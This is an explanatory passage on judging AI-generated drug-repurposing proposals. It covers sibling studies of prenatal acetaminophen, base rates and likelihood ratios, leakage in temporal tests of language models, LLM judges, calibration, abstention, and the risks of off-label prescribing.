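The claim that taking acetaminophen (Tylenol or paracetamol) in pregnancy causes autism depends on observational studies because nobody has run a trial large enough to test it. More than half of pregnant women take the drug, usually for pain or fever. In *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for studies of autism, ADHD and related problems in children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. They scored each study from 1 to 4 for several kinds of bias, averaged the scores and counted results. They didn't calculate a pooled estimate because they judged the studies too different. Of 46 studies, 27 found more problems in exposed children, 9 found no significant link and 4 found fewer problems. Only 8 were about autism.

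Prada and colleagues concluded that the evidence was consistent with an association, and advised pregnant women to limit their use of the drug. In September 2025 President Trump went further and advised pregnant women not to take it, citing autism (Dolan, 2026, *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link*).

A count of papers can't remove a bias that the papers share. Mothers take acetaminophen because they have an infection, a migraine or some other trouble, and the trouble itself, or genes that contribute to it, might affect the child. If most studies adjust for this poorly, most will err in the same direction, and 27 agreeing papers are little better than one. Prada and colleagues did consider confounding by indication when they scored the studies. But they gave every kind of bias equal weight in the average, so a study with a fatal flaw in one respect could still score well, a limitation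 they acknowledge. (They also repeated the analysis with double weight on confounding.)

In a Swedish study published in 2024, Ahlqvist and colleagues followed 2,480,797 children born from 1995 to 2019. They identified the mothers' use of acetaminophen from midwives' interviews during pregnancy and, for later births, prescription records. Across all the children, autism was slightly more common among those exposed. The association disappeared when the researchers compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy and not in another. Siblings share a mother, a home and about half of their genes, so this comparison removes much of what differs between families.

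| Comparison | Autism, exposed against unexposed | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, all children | 1.05 | 1.02 to 1.08 |
| Sweden, siblings | 0.98 | 0.93 to 1.04 |
| Japan, siblings | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.16 |
| Hong Kong, siblings | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.11 |

The Swedish results for ADHD followed the same pattern, with a ratio of 1.07 among all children and 0.98 among siblings.

Prada and colleagues rated the Swedish study as having a high risk of bias because it probably missed most of the drug's users. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* reports that only about 7.5 percent of the mothers had recorded use, against around 50 percent in other studies. This is a serious objection. As a rough calculation, if half of all mothers really took the drug, about 46 percent of the "unexposed" group did too (42.5 / 92.5), and a true increase of 20 percent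 would look like about 10 percent. The dilution could be worse among siblings, because a pair counts only if the two records differ, and some of those differences will be errors. Sibling comparisons can also remove part of a real effect if the drug acts through something that siblings share.

The Hong Kong study is valuable for those reasons. In *Prenatal Acetaminophen (Paracetamol) Use and the Risk of Autism*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) used electronic health records from 2001 to 2023 and included the mother's acetaminophen use before pregnancy as a negative control. That use could hardly have affected the fetus, but it was also associated with the children's diagnoses. At least part of the link in ordinary comparisons therefore seems to come from something about mothers who take painkillers, not from the drug's action in the womb. The sibling comparison again found no association.

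Reviews since 2025 mostly agree with the sibling studies, but they provide less independent support than they appear to. Sheikh, Allotey and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal paracetamol (acetaminophen) use during pregnancy and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, assessed nine earlier reviews and had low or critically low confidence in all of them. D’Antonio, Flacco and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*, pooled the sibling studies on autism and got an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03), but the Swedish study supplied 97 percent of the weight, so the pooled result is not an independent confirmation of that study.

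Prada and colleagues found that better studies were more likely to show a link, but in a later review that Dolan reports on, the apparent risk shrank as weaker studies were excluded. The two sides disagree about what makes a study good. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* notes that some of the strongest associations come from studies that measure the drug in cord blood or a newborn's first stool. These studies don't depend on a mother's memory, but they are small and still compare different families. When ordinary comparisons show an increase in risk of about 5 percent, differences between families are a greater concern than errors of memory, so the sibling studies deserve more weight. They make a substantial effect of ordinary use unlikely, but they are less informative about heavy use over many weeks, which few of them could examine separately. D'Antonio and colleagues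 warn that avoiding the drug has its own risks, because untreated fever and pain can lead to miscarriage, early birth or birth defects.

### When to stop and when to run a trial

| Test | Reason to stop | Reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | No safe dose or route gets enough free drug to the diseased tissue | The free drug reaches the working concentration there |
| Artifact | The effect vanishes in the right human cells, or a general side effect explains it | The effect persists in human tissue and depends on the proposed target |
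| Genetics | Variants that imitate the drug raise the risk of the disease | Variants that imitate the drug lower the risk, and the gene is clear |
| Patient records | A careful comparison finds harm, or a narrow interval around no effect | The benefit persists against a similar drug, and negative controls show nothing |

The vetter can continue after an empty result, because many good targets have no known genetic variant and a study with few cases can miss a large benefit. A drug may also still work when its proposed mechanism fails. Baricitinib, for example, helped COVID-19 patients, although the effect on viral entry that led to its selection probably contributed little. When a mechanism fails, the vetter should drop the original argument and check whether another argument for the drug passes the same tests.

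A trial is reasonable when a safe dose can reach the drug's target, the laboratory effect has held up after a search for artifacts, and genetic or clinical evidence from people also supports the link. For a fatal disease with no treatment, a small trial may be worth running with less evidence. Patient records alone should not lead to wide use, however many patients they cover. Observational studies once made estrogen look protective against dementia, but later trials did not confirm this. The trial should also enroll the kind of people the evidence describes. If a drug seems to delay the onset of dementia in people with diabetes, the trial should enroll people who do not yet have symptoms and follow them for years. That costs far more than a two-year trial in patients who already have symptoms, which may be why sponsors so often run the shorter one.

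## Estimating how likely a proposal is to be true

By this stage a vetter usually has mixed results, such as sound papers for one link, a doubtful cell study for another and perhaps some genetic support. Whether to drop the proposal, test it further or try it in a patient depends on how likely it is to be true. The best starting point is the small share of drug-disease pairs that work, which the vetter then adjusts for each piece of evidence. The system's own score is a poor substitute for this estimate.

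### Why a score is not a probability

Most ranking systems give each drug-disease pair a number between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.92 does not necessarily mean a 92 percent chance that the drug works. In the notes it publishes with the scores, Every Cure warns that they "indicate biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". Yet people close to these systems sometimes encourage reading the scores as probabilities. Marrs-Riggs and Roche (2025), in *Every Cure*, quote David Fajgenbaum as saying that his platform can quantify the likelihood of each drug treating every disease, and ARPA-H calls the output a "probability of efficacy".

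One problem is the mix of examples that a program learns from. Developers often train on about as many false pairs as true ones, although in reality false pairs outnumber true ones by thousands to one. If a score is accurate for the training mix, a short formula corrects it for the real one:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of a true pair in reality / odds of a true pair in training)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a score of 0.92 means odds of 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. With equal numbers of true and false pairs in training, the training odds are 1. If one pair in 10,000 works in reality, the odds that the scored pair works are 11.5 × (1 / 9,999), or about 0.001, which is a probability of about 0.1 percent instead of 92 percent.

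A language model generates a confidence figure such as "80 percent" the same way it generates any other text. Unless somebody has compared such figures with outcomes, nobody knows how often the claims it rates 80 percent likely turn out to be true.

### How many endorsed pairs are real

Every Cure's 4,000 drugs and 18,000 diseases make 72 million pairs. (Its own count is 75 million, probably because the other two figures are rounded.) The rest of this calculation rests on assumptions, not measurements:

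- **Base rate:** 1 pair in 10,000 truly works, which makes 7,200 true pairs and 71,992,800 false ones.
- **Sensitivity,** the share of true pairs that the system endorses, is 90 percent. It endorses 6,480 true pairs.
- **Specificity** is 99.9 percent, so the system wrongly endorses 0.1 percent of the false pairs, or about 72,000.

The share of endorsed pairs that are real is 6,480 / (6,480 + 72,000), or about 8 percent. A system that errs on only one false pair in a thousand is still wrong about eleven of every twelve pairs it endorses. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, since it would raise the share to only 9 percent. The base rate and the specificity matter far more:

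| Base rate | Specificity | True pairs endorsed | False pairs endorsed | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 64,800 | 71,900 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 6,480 | 72,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 648 | 72,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 6,480 | 720,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 6,480 | 7,200 | 47% |

The assumed base rate is at least reasonable. TxGNN's graph records 9,388 treatments among about 136 million possible pairs, or 1 in 14,500, and some treatments must remain undiscovered. But doctors already use many of the true pairs. If they know half of the 7,200, only about 4 percent of the endorsed pairs that look new are real.

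A specificity of 99.9 percent is also hard to verify. A developer would need about 3,000 pairs known to be false, and the system would have to reject every one, to be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. Few developers have that many well-documented failures. (The 8 percent is also an average over everything the system endorses. The top of the list should do better, but how much better depends on the system.)

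### Updating on further evidence

Each new piece of evidence changes the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the proposal is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

For example, if 80 percent of true proposals and 20 percent of false ones pass a laboratory check, a pass has a ratio of 4. A proposal with an 8 percent chance of being true has odds of 0.09. If it passes, the odds become 0.36 and the probability rises to about 26 percent. If it fails, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the probability drops to about 2 percent. A typical endorsed pair that passes a fairly good check is therefore still more likely to be false than true.

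Asking a language model for its opinion moves the odds much less. Most of the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested accepted every true claim but also 50 to 83 percent of the false ones, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by only 1.2 to 2. That would raise a probability of 8 percent to between 10 and 15 percent. GPT-4o missed so many true claims that its "yes" multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, which is close to worthless. The test included only 11 true claims, too few to show that a "no" from one of the other models is decisive, even though they rejected none of the 11. A model that accepts just 72 percent of true claims could get all 11 right by luck.

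Vetters can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent checks, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the probability from 8 percent to 59 percent (odds of 0.09 × 16 = 1.44). But if the second check is a language model using the same papers as the first, its result will usually match the first whether or not the proposal is true. Its ratio, given the first result, is then close to 1, and the probability stays near the 26 percent reached after the first check. The same applies to the original ranking. If a knowledge graph ranked a pair highly because of three papers, a vetter who reads those papers and finds them persuasive has learned mainly that the graph represents their findings correctly.

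Language models do not yet do this updating reliably. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a test built from 96,000 biological hypotheses with known answers, such as whether a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in a given line of cancer cells. A model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each result states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers compared the change in the model's odds with the change that the outcomes justified.

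Every model tested changed the odds too much in response to results. The worst, a small open model answering without reasoning, made updates about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale, so when it raised the odds tenfold, the evidence justified an increase of about a third. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also changed them too much, though by less. The order of the results affected some models' answers, which it shouldn't. All the models also gave less weight than biologists would to results from a different drug with the same mechanism, a kind of evidence that drug repurposing relies on heavily. A vetter can reasonably use a model to find evidence, but should separately do the multiplication that updates the odds.

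### Testing a system on later findings

The sensitivity and specificity in these calculations have to come from testing the system on proposals with known answers. Developers usually hide some known treatments at random, train the system on the rest, and see whether it recovers the hidden ones. Scores are often very high. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (Polanco and Newman, 2025) reports an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95 for several methods. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true drug-disease pair ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

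Among 72 million pairs, an AUC of 0.95 means that the average true pair has 3.6 million false ones ranked above it. Polanco and Newman also report that average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was almost a thousand times better than chance. If chance were 1 in 10,000, average precision would still be only about 10 percent.

Hiding facts at random also lets answers leak into the training data. *VitaGraph* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.914 for a standard program on DRKG, a widely used repurposing graph, and shows that overlap between the training and test sets substantially affected the result. The "repurposing" task was to predict links between drugs and genes, rather than between drugs and diseases. The overlap can be an exact duplicate or the same fact recorded under another relation. Hiding every treatment for a disease, as TxGNN's developers did, is stricter, but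 the graph still contains what researchers learned after a treatment succeeded, such as a protein they studied only because the drug worked.

A better test imitates the position of someone making the prediction at the time:

1. Choose a cut-off date and remove everything that became known later, including later edits to old records.
2. Have the system rank its candidates.
3. Score the ranking against trials and approvals from after that date.
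4. Compare the result with a simple rule, such as "pick whatever has had the most trials".

Removing later knowledge requires a date on every fact. *THBKG* (Siu, Mudaliar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a knowledge graph with 11.1 million edges, nearly all dated, that researchers can rewind to any year. Siu and colleagues used the graph to predict which pairings of a drug target and a disease would move from phase 2 to phase 3 trials within three years, based only on evidence from before each pairing entered phase 2. In an average field of medicine, the ten top-ranked pairings advanced 4.3 to 4.5 times as often as the rest.

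That gain is useful, but all of these pairings had already reached patients, and 9 percent of those in the test set advanced. That base rate is hundreds of times higher than the rate for an untested pairing. Advancing to phase 3 also partly reflects a sponsor's willingness to continue and doesn't prove that a drug works. Targets entering phase 2 for the first time matter most for discovery, but they accounted for only 170 pairings, too few to show whether the graph helped.

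Language models are harder to test this way because nobody can undo their training. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models to predict which of 675 phase 3 cancer trials had run to completion. In a separate test, Fezzi gave the models only a trial's design, without its title or registry number, and asked them to identify the trial. For 43 to 69 percent of the trials, they returned the exact eight-digit registry number, which nobody could guess from a design. The models had clearly memorized many of the trials, and often the outcomes as well.

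The trial records also leaked the outcome. ClinicalTrials.gov replaces a trial's planned enrollment with the number of patients who actually joined, which is lower when a trial stops early. The ratio of actual to planned enrollment predicted completion with an AUC of 0.755, although planned enrollment alone had no predictive value.

Without the enrollment figures, Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUC of 0.90 and GPT-5.5 had one of 0.84. On 136 other trials that ended after GPT-5.5's training cut-off, their AUCs fell to 0.72 and 0.65, and the other two models were no longer clearly better than chance. Some of the drop may be because the later trials were harder to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 could have seen about two-thirds of the later outcomes in training, but its lead over GPT-5.5 was no larger on those trials than on the rest, so memorization probably doesn't explain the lead. The remaining skill seems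 real but modest. It is skill at predicting whether trials finish, and lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 16 percent of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on forecasting questions made from 4,760 dated scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79 percent of the time, but no model was right more than 53 percent of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, which is close to chance. GPT-5.4 once rejected a real finding about safer opioid painkillers as too specific to be likely and accepted an altered, false version. A model's clear explanation of how a drug might work is weak evidence that the drug will work, though the models tested are older than today's best and the questions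 covered eight sciences rather than medicine alone.

### False pairs and much-studied drugs

The choice of false pairs in a test matters as much as the choice of true ones. A random false pair, such as an antifungal cream and schizophrenia, is easy to reject, so a test full of them inflates the measured specificity. Semaglutide for Alzheimer's disease is much harder to reject, because published papers supported it before it failed in trials.

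Every Cure's *Deep dive* describes an evaluation that uses failed trials in this way. It also scores the system on recent successful trials and known off-label uses, in addition to the usual true pairs. Its main measure is recall at n, the share of test pairs that appear among the top n of the whole list. A good system has high recall for treatments that work and low recall for known failures.

Poorly chosen false pairs can distort a test in less obvious ways. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier version of their benchmark left out any target that later entered a trial for any disease. This exclusion used knowledge of the future and made the false pairs easier in earlier years, so both the models and a simple rule that used no model appeared to get worse over time.

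In the corrected test, six open language models predict which targets will enter a first trial for a given disease in the coming year. For each correct target, the test includes about ten incorrect ones, all of which companies had already tried in related diseases.

| Source of the ranking | AUC after the models' training cut-offs |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Model with evidence from before the decision | 0.72 to 0.77 |
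| Model with evidence from today's graph | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Count of the target's earlier trials in the same field | about 0.75 |

The models did about as well as a count of earlier trials, so their skill may only reflect which targets are popular. The large gain from using today's graph is spurious, because for most of the true answers the evidence included the trial that the model was supposed to predict. Siu and colleagues tested only models with up to 70 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, so the best current systems might do better.

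Popularity distorts drug rankings in the same way. A well-known drug such as metformin has thousands of papers and many edges in any graph, so it is near everything and scores well for many diseases. Every Cure calls such entries "frequent flyers" and measures them with entropy:

drug entropy = −Σ p(d) × log_N p(d)

Here p(d) is the share of the top n pairs that involve drug d, and N is the number of drugs. The result is 1 if all drugs appear equally often and 0 if one drug appears in every pair. If the top n pairs were split equally among ten of 4,000 drugs, the result would be 0.28.

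A vetter who has only one proposal can check how the drug scores for other diseases. If metformin scores 0.9 for half the diseases in the list, a score of 0.9 for this one is little evidence for the proposal. Developers can also shuffle the graph's edges while keeping the number of edges on each drug and disease the same. Any accuracy that remains comes from the popularity of the drugs and diseases, because the shuffle has destroyed the biological information.

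### HypoKG and language models as judges

Because real outcomes are scarce, many developers have a language model grade the hypotheses instead. *HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026) tested what these grades measure. Six models wrote 13,200 hypotheses based on 550 paths from a knowledge graph, each leading from an enzyme through several intermediate steps to a rare disease. Some prompts gave the whole path, others only the enzyme and the disease, and others only the enzyme. Language models then graded each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on relevance, mechanistic detail, testability, novelty, and whether the strength of the claim fitted the evidence.

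| What the model received | Total, of 25 | Testability | Claim fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 12.43 | 4.04 | 1.55 |
| Enzyme and disease | 16.68 | 3.92 | 2.58 |
| Whole path | 15.14 | 3.47 | 2.81 |

(The last row is for the better of two prompts that gave the path.) The models scored highest overall when they knew the enzyme and the disease but none of the steps between them. Without a given path, they could invent a neat mechanism, which the judges rewarded. When given only the enzyme, the models mostly wrote about common diseases instead of the intended one, but still scored over 4 for testability, since an experiment can be easy to run even if it is irrelevant to the question.

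Three experts rated a sample of hypotheses from 55 of the paths on the last criterion, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Hypotheses written from the path scored 3.48 and those written without it scored 2.11, a larger gap than in the model judges' ratings. In 50 of the 55 cases, all three experts agreed that the hypotheses written without the path contained speculative leaps.

Okonkwo and colleagues also scrambled the intermediate steps of the paths. The score for fitting the evidence fell from 2.81 to 2.01, which suggests that the models had been using the order of the steps. But none of these scores shows whether a hypothesis is true, and one built on a nonsensical path could still get a respectable grade, because the total fell by only 1.3 points out of 25 and the novelty score hardly changed.

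Two judges may agree because they share the same preferences. In HypoKG, the two judges' total scores had a correlation of 0.78, and they agreed least on whether the claim fitted the evidence. Their scores for the same hypothesis differed by 2.1 points on average, more than the average difference between hypotheses written with and without the path. Averages over thousands of hypotheses can still reveal a difference that small, but a vetter can't detect it from the scores for one hypothesis.

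In *Accelerating Drug Repurposing with AI*, the best-performing models and prompts recognized about the same share of true claims in benchmark cases as in cases derived from biological pathways. Their precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was lower in the pathway cases, which is another reason for caution outside standard test cases.

Before using a judge's verdict as evidence, a developer should measure how often the judge accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones, since the ratio of the first rate to the second is the likelihood ratio for an acceptance. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) shows how this measurement can go wrong. In a private project on simulated nursing notes, developers planted 69 errors to test a model judge. Human reviewers checked some of the notes, confirmed 22 of the planted errors, rejected 9 and identified 79 other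 problems.

Software designed to score a judge would turn these counts into a precision of 71 percent and a recall of 22 percent. But the records contained no judge output, so the figures described only the planted errors and the reviewers. Chang and Zhu recommend recording separately what the developers planted, what the judge reported without seeing the planted list, how people ruled on each report, and what else people found. This single project doesn't show how common the mistake is.

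### Calibration

A system can rank proposals well and still state misleading probabilities. Calibration tests the probabilities by grouping past proposals by stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. An invented system with 1,000 tested proposals might produce this reliability table:

| Stated probability | Proposals | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 8 | 2% |
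| 20% | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| 50% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 80% | 100 | 28 | 28% |

The ranking is good, since proposals in the top group came true 14 times as often as those in the bottom group. The probabilities are far too high. The Brier score combines both qualities in one number:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the proposal came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and this system scores 0.128. Giving every proposal the overall rate of 8.4 percent would score 0.077, so the system's probabilities, as they stand, are less accurate than using that rate every time.

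Recalibration can rescue them. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to past outcomes:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

The corrected probability is q. For this table, a = −1.9 and b = 0.68 fit well, and they lower 80 percent to about 28 percent and 50 percent to 13 percent. The Brier score falls to about 0.070, slightly better than the constant forecast. Recalibration keeps the proposals in the same order, so it cannot fix a bad ranking. A developer should fit a and b on one set of outcomes and report the score on another, because the score on the data used for fitting usually overstates how well the correction works.

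Real systems show the same pattern. In Fezzi's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 of a constant forecast, and Platt scaling improved it to 0.148. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less correction, going from 0.101 to 0.091. (These figures come from the trials that the models partly remembered, so they flatter the forecasts.)

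On EDB-Bio, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75, but their Brier scores were no better than always answering 50 percent. The probabilities they gave were too low. Exactly half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, but most specific hypotheses outside the test are false, so low probabilities may be sensible there. Telling the models about the even split improved their calibration a little but made their ranking worse. Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model with the Brier score as its reward, which favors honest probabilities. A related version reached a Brier score of 0.177, against 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. When they trained that version on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses.

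Language models err in the other direction on medical exam questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that every model it tested on 2,487 such questions was overconfident. The models' stated confidence had Brier scores from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for a very small model (lower is better). The probability that a model computes internally for its chosen answer predicted correctness somewhat better, with scores from 0.09 to 0.35. All of these models are now old, and exam questions have settled answers, unlike repurposing proposals.

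A model's confidence can also change with the wording of the prompt. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* asked models to identify where in the brain patients' seizures began. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the models' average confidence by 14 percent, and a more elaborate style of prompting raised it by 35 percent, but high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer.

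A correction learned on exam questions would therefore worsen the models' errors on EDB-Bio, and one learned on EDB-Bio could make the models more overconfident about exams. Changes in the base rate also make calibration unreliable. In the data for THBKG, 22.8 percent of the pairings in the training years advanced to phase 3, compared with 9.3 percent in the test years, partly because some later pairings had had less time to advance. Probabilities calibrated on the first group would be more than twice as high as they should be for the second. Developers need to recalibrate on recent proposals of the same kind as those they want to judge.

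### Conformal prediction and abstention

A system may do better to give no answer than to give a doubtful one. Conformal prediction is a way to decide when to abstain, using past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a developer has 99 proposals that worked and 99 that failed, none of them used in training, and accepts a 10 percent error rate for each group:

1. For each proposal that worked, compute its error, 1 − p. Sort the errors and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If it is 0.75, "works" remains possible for any new proposal with p of at least 0.25.
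2. For each proposal that failed, the error is p. If the 90th smallest is 0.40, "fails" remains possible for any new proposal with p of at most 0.40.
3. Report every answer that remains possible. A proposal with p = 0.6 gets "works", one with p = 0.1 gets "fails", and one with p = 0.3 gets both, which means that the system abstains.

The method guarantees that the reported answers will include the right one for at least 90 percent of the proposals that work and at least 90 percent of those that fail. This holds even if p is not calibrated, but only if new proposals resemble the past cases, which is doubtful if companies tested only the most promising ones.

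The guarantee also allows the system to label up to 10 percent of failures "works", which would be about 7 million errors among 72 million pairs. A "works" label does not mean that a pair has a 90 percent chance of working. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the developer would need at least 999 known failures, and the base-rate calculation would still apply.

Developers who let a system abstain should report how often it answers as well as how often it is right. Otherwise a system can look accurate by answering only the easy questions.

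### Few tests and missing failures

All of these methods require known outcomes, and few proposals ever have one. According to RARE Daily's *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026), the money will support laboratory and clinical testing over three years. If the full $76 million went to the minimum of 30 candidates that ARPA-H requires, each would get about $2.5 million. At that price, testing all of the roughly 78,000 endorsed pairs in the base-rate example would cost about $200 billion.

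Thirty outcomes also aren't enough to calibrate a system. If 6 of the 30 succeeded, the observed success rate would be 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 39 percent. The 30 would also be the pairs that reviewers liked best, so developers would learn little from them about lower-ranked pairs. Developers could correct for this by picking some lower-ranked pairs at random for cheap laboratory tests. If they tested one in 50 of a group, each result would count for 50 pairs in the estimate.

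Unpublished failures also bias the estimate. If 10 of 100 tested proposals work, and investigators publish 80 percent of the successes but only 30 percent of the failures, readers will see 8 successes and 27 failures. The success rate will appear to be 23 percent instead of 10 percent. A system trained on those papers will learn the inflated rate, and a reliability table built from the same papers will make overconfident probabilities look accurate.

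A public register of predictions could fix much of this if developers entered each prediction before anyone tested it. An entry would need the drug and disease, the stated probability, the version of the system, the cutoff date for its evidence, and the result that would count as success. Someone would then have to record what happened, even if nobody tested the prediction.

The reason for a failure also matters. Of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset, the reported reason was trouble recruiting patients for 28 percent and business, funding or administrative issues for 17 percent. No reason was reported for another 10 percent. A register that counted all of these trials as evidence against the drug would underrate good predictions.

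Parts of such a register already exist. Every Cure publishes its scores for every pair and updates them about four times a year, so anyone can save a dated copy and compare it with later trials. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of its records. But nobody has to link the scores to the trial records. A trial can also take years, and by then developers will have replaced the system that made the prediction. In the meantime, developers could recalibrate using cell experiments and patient records, which give quicker results, as long as they report the probability of passing that test and not of helping patients.

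## Deciding whether to prescribe off label

A proposal can pass several checks and still be more likely false than true. A researcher can respond by planning a trial, but a doctor may have a patient who cannot wait for one. The doctor has to judge whether this patient is better off with the drug than without it. That depends on the evidence, but also on what else the patient could take and how much harm the drug could do.

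### How common off-label prescribing is, and how much harm it does

In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used a 2001 national survey of American doctors to examine why they prescribed 160 common drugs. They estimated that 21 percent of the uses were off label, and that 73 percent of those had little or no scientific support. Roughly 15 percent of all uses were therefore both off label and poorly supported. Some drugs were mostly used off label, including the epilepsy drug gabapentin (83 percent) and the antidepressant amitriptyline (81 percent).

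Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, compared 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the patients' diagnoses. They counted 25 percent as off label when they accepted any of a patient's diagnoses as a reason for the drug, and nearly 44 percent when they accepted only the diagnosis linked to the prescription. They report that 54 percent of prescriptions went to people with a condition that made the drug inadvisable. That figure is probably much too high, because they matched drugs with broad categories of disease. A British study they cite found such prescriptions in about 4 of every 1,000 patients taking several drugs.

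The best evidence on harm comes from Quebec, where Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues followed 151,305 new prescriptions for 46,021 primary care patients in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016). The doctors' electronic records had fields for the reason for each prescription and its outcome, so the researchers did not have to guess which uses were off label. The Rheumatologist reports that 11.8 percent of the prescriptions were off label, and that about four in five of those lacked strong evidence.

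On-label prescriptions had 12.5 recorded adverse events per 10,000 months of use, compared with 21.7 for off-label prescriptions without strong evidence. After adjusting for differences between patients, Eguale and colleagues estimated the increase at 54 percent (confidence interval 37 to 72 percent), or about one extra event for every 120 patients treated for a year. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the increase was 10 percent and could have been due to chance.

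Some of the difference may come from the patients themselves. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* quotes an outside expert saying that people who get drugs off label are often more vulnerable to begin with, which may be why companies left them out of trials. The study probably also undercounted events in every group. Patients who saw the same doctor more consistently had more recorded events, presumably because their doctors noticed more.

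### Why a known safety record may not carry over

Repurposed drugs are attractive mainly because doctors already know their side effects, but doctors know them from particular patients who took a particular dose for a particular time. Off-label use can depart from those conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* gives the examples of a doctor who prescribes a drug for years after an eight-week trial, and one who tries to prevent a disease with a drug tested only as a treatment.

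The length of treatment matters because some harms take years to appear. At the usual dose, hydroxychloroquine rarely damages the retina in the first ten years, but it does so in about a fifth of patients who take it for more than twenty years. Doctors would never have seen this harm in people who took the drug for only a few months to prevent malaria.

Age and illness can change a drug's risk just as much. Doctors have long prescribed antipsychotics off label to calm people with dementia. The FDA reviewed placebo-controlled trials in these patients and found that about 4.5 percent of those on the drugs died within ten weeks, compared with 2.6 percent on placebo. Decades of use in younger people with schizophrenia had not revealed this risk.

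Weak kidneys or a weak liver can turn a normal dose into an overdose. If a patient's kidneys clear a drug at a third of the normal rate, and the body has no other way to remove it, the average level in the blood will settle at three times normal. Other medicines can have the same effect. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks the enzyme that breaks down sirolimus and raises exposure to sirolimus about elevenfold. McGill University's *BEWARE* reports that in the Quebec study, the risk of an adverse event was over five times as high in patients on eight or more drugs as in those on one or two.

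The level of a drug in the blood can change even when the dose doesn't, so a doctor who relies on the dose alone won't see the change. In *A Placebo-Controlled Exploratory Trial of Sirolimus for Tocilizumab-Resistant Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (Koga, Sumiyoshi and colleagues, 2025), one patient took 2 mg of sirolimus a day. The level in her blood was 9.2 nanograms per milliliter after a week and 27.8 after sixteen weeks. American doctors who had used the drug for this disease aimed for 5 to 10. The timing of her blood samples may explain part of the rise.

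### The same evidence in two patients

Suppose a drug has a 26 percent chance of working, the figure for a typical endorsed proposal that has also passed a fairly good laboratory check. Suppose also, generously, that if it works for a disease, it works in every patient with that disease. Two people ask for it. One has a fatal disease, no treatment left and about six months to live. The other has a mild, chronic skin disease that a cream mostly controls. All the numbers except the 26 percent are invented.

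| | Fatal disease, no options | Mild chronic disease |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the drug works | 24 more months of life | The equivalent of 10 more healthy days in a year |
| Possible harm | 10% chance of immediate death, which costs 6 months | 20% chance of minor side effects (5 healthy days) and 0.5% chance of lasting injury (730 healthy days) |
| Expected gain | 0.9 × 0.26 × 24 = 5.6 months | 0.26 × 10 = 2.6 days |
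| Expected loss | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months | 0.2 × 5 + 0.005 × 730 = 4.65 days |
| Balance | 5.0 months gained | About 2 days lost |
| Chance of working at which gain equals loss | 3% | 47% |

(The 0.9 is there because a patient who dies at once cannot benefit.) The first patient has good reason to try the drug even if the 26 percent is several times too high, but the second would need much better evidence.

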